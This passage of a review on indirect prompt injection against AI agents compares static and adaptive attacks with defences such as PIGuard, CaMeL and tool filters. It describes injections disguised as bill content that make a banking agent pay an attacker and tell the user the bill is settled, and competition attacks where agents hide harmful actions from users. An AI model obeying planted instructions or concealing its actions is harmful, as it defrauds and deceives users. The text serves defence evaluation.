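It remains unconfirmed which defences the AutoHijacker paper tested, how often the attack succeeded with and without them, and which defence held up best. The re-test by Hou and colleagues can't supply these results because it included no undefended agent.

The latest version of *AutoDojo* describes AutoHijacker's memory as holding the best- and worst-scoring past injections, learned offline over a batch of question-answering documents. If this is right, AutoHijacker can learn about a defence, such as what a detector lets through, only if that defence is running while it builds the memory.

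### Injections tested against AgentDojo's defences

Chen and colleagues tested three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with each of four defences that come with AgentDojo. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Delimiters | Request repeated | Detector | Tool filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stock injections | 32.9% | 15.3% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| AgentVigil | 39.2% | 17.8% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
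| IterInject | 47.8% | 18.8% | 14.9% | 4.1% | 0.4% |

IterInject's lead over the stock injections shrank from 15 points without a defence to less than one point (4 cases out of 510) with the detector. This may be because IterInject refined its injections against an undefended agent, which is a simpler explanation than defences stopping adaptive attacks about as well as static ones. Chen and colleagues describe the test as checking whether optimised injections "remain effective" when the defences are switched on, which suggests that the optimisation was done without defences. An attack optimised against the detector could do considerably better than 4.1%.

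The tool filter held up because it restricts the agent's tools before the agent reads any outside data. A model picks the tools that the user's request calls for, and the agent can't use any others during that task. If the user wants a summary of a web page, the agent has no email tool, so instructions in the page can't make it send an email. With the filter, all three attacks succeeded in only about 2 of 510 cases, although they differed a lot in strength without a defence.

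The filter prevents the agent from responding to what it finds. If a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list, nobody can know which tools it needs until it has read the list. Chen, Zhang and Tramer argue that CaMeL and IPIGuard, which fix the agent's plan before it sees untrusted data, similarly give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. The filter also offers no protection when the user's task needs the same tool as the attack. An agent that has to pay a bill must have a payment tool, and a false bill can name the attacker's account.

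The usefulness lost to the tool filter in this test is unconfirmed, but *AutoDojo* has figures for other system designs.

### Injections optimised against each defence

The AutoDojo attack runs against the agent with its defence switched on. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier injections, guesses the type of defence and writes a new injection. It does this six times for each attack goal, and the only feedback is the number of cases in which each injection succeeded. The tests cover 389 AgentDojo cases from the banking, Slack and travel settings. They leave out the workspace setting, where attacks succeed least often, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be on the full benchmark.

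The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, the most vulnerable of the five main victim models. Clean utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

| Defence | Type | Clean utility | Static attack | AutoDojo attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
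| PromptGuard | Detector | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Detector | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | System | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | System | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | System | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | System | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how a static test can mislead. It blocked every static injection, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Liu and Xiao worked on both PIGuard and AutoHijacker.

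In one example, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The static injection openly addresses the AI assistant, and PIGuard removes nearly all of it. AutoDojo's injection looks like part of the bill and lists a small fee and an updated payee account. PIGuard lets it through because none of its sentences reads as a command. The agent then pays the attacker and tells the user that the bill is settled.

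Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside data. *AutoDojo* sorts user tasks into three groups on this basis. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address that gives the new address. Others name the action but leave a detail to the data, such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file. The most open requests let the data determine the action, as with the to-do list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified cases, 31.1% of cases with a missing detail and 54.2% of cases where the data determined the action. An earlier version of *AutoDojo* put the last figure at 64%. The revised figure is still a rough estimate, because it represents 13 of 24 cases built from only four user tasks. But the order makes sense, because an agent told to take its instructions from a document has little basis for rejecting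 instructions it finds there.

### When static attacks do better

The static attack beat AutoDojo in several rows of the table, mostly where the defence was weak or absent. On an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash, the static attack succeeded 50.4% of the time and AutoDojo 34.7%. The static attack is a blunt command, which works well if nothing filters it out, while AutoDojo's injections are subtler and less forceful. AutoDojo also has to return a newly written injection, even when one of the existing attacks it started from scored higher. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the higher of the two success rates in each row is the better guide to risk.

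Four earlier adaptive attacks, including AgentVigil, did much worse than the static template on an undefended GPT-4o-mini. The best of them reached 23.1%, though all four ran on smaller budgets than in their own papers. Adaptive attacks are therefore not necessarily stronger than static ones, and a defence test should include both.

More information about the defence doesn't always help the attacker. When AutoDojo gave its optimising model the reasons for each failure and PIGuard's internal scores, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model optimised for getting past the filter and wrote injections that no longer steered the agent well. An attack that learns only from full successes, as a batch method can, at least avoids rewarding text that passes the filter but fails to steer the agent.

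These figures are still far from a worst case. According to *AutoDojo*, Nasr and colleagues (2026) broke most prompt-level and detector defences in more than 90% of cases, using full knowledge of the defence, large amounts of computing power and advice from human experts. They did not test system designs.

### What the strongest defences cost

CaMeL was the most secure defence in the AutoDojo tests, with at most 1.8% of attacks succeeding on any of the five models. In CaMeL, one language model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second reads the untrusted data but can't call tools. Before a tool runs, the software checks where each parameter came from. With no attack present, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 26.3% on GPT-4o-mini and from 89.5% to 38.6% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most users would probably reject an agent that fails at more than half of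 the tasks it could otherwise do.

ROPE seems to offer a better trade-off. It blocks a tool call when a sensitive parameter comes from untrusted content, and it reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility without an attack by 7 percentage points, or four of the 57 user tasks. But four of ROPE's five developers also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

A defence that barely reduces utility on one benchmark may reduce it much more on another. Progent uses a language model to decide which actions to permit based on the user's request. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's utility by under 4 points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, it reduced clean utility from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE kept clean utility at 43.3% on AgentDyn and limited the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.9%.

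### A model trained to ignore injections

Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. It trains on pairs of answers, one to the legitimate instruction and one to the planted instruction, and learns to favour the first. The injections appear in random positions so that the model doesn't just learn to ignore instructions in one part of the text.

Chen, Zhang and Tramer tried six templates on it, using some of AgentDojo's hardest tasks. Five never succeeded, and the sixth succeeded in 3.12% of cases. AutoInject, their attack trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 21.88%. These percentages match 1 and 7 successes in 32 cases, which is a small sample. AutoInject's standard budget also allows up to 260 trials per case, while each template is a single fixed text, so some of the gap may come from the extra attempts. Even so, the result suggests that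 the model's training protects it much better against familiar templates than against a search.

A model may also protect itself by asking before it acts. Chen, Zhang and Tramer found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification, which AgentDojo's automatic tests can't handle. They suggest training models to confirm sensitive operations. But *AutoDojo* cites a 2026 paper, *ASPI*, which found that agents became much easier to hijack when they were clarifying an ambiguous request. Asking probably helps only if the agent takes its answer from the user and not from planted text.

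### How frontier agents fare

Newer models resist many injections without any added defence. In the AutoDojo tests, 0.3% of static attacks and 1.8% of adaptive attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding PIGuard was a poor trade because it reduced the adaptive attack success rate to 0.8% but lowered clean utility from 70.2% to 47.4%.

Human attackers still succeed against AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are higher than a typical outsider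 could expect, because participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they needed the agent to take.

But the rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), using about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 80% of scenarios. The successes must therefore have clustered in some scenarios, although uneven effort by participants could explain part of this. An attacker who can choose the scenario can therefore succeed more often than the average rate.

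The competition also suggests that an attacker using a method like AutoHijacker would do better to build its memory on a strong model. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. These results fit the failed transfer to GPT-5 that Hofer and colleagues observed.

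Developers' own tests are more recent, but they use different scenarios and attackers, so their figures can't be used for a ranking. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* takes its headline figure from the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. That figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, and it fell to 0.5% with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition. A commentary on the next system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

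OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 show that indirect attacks are much harder to stop than direct ones, in which the user tries to override the rules. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a month later, so these figures describe an older generation of models.

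Google's figures for its newest models remain unconfirmed, so the evidence on Gemini comes from outside tests. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran the successful competition attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, so nobody had searched for attacks against it, and a determined attacker could probably succeed more than 16% of the time.
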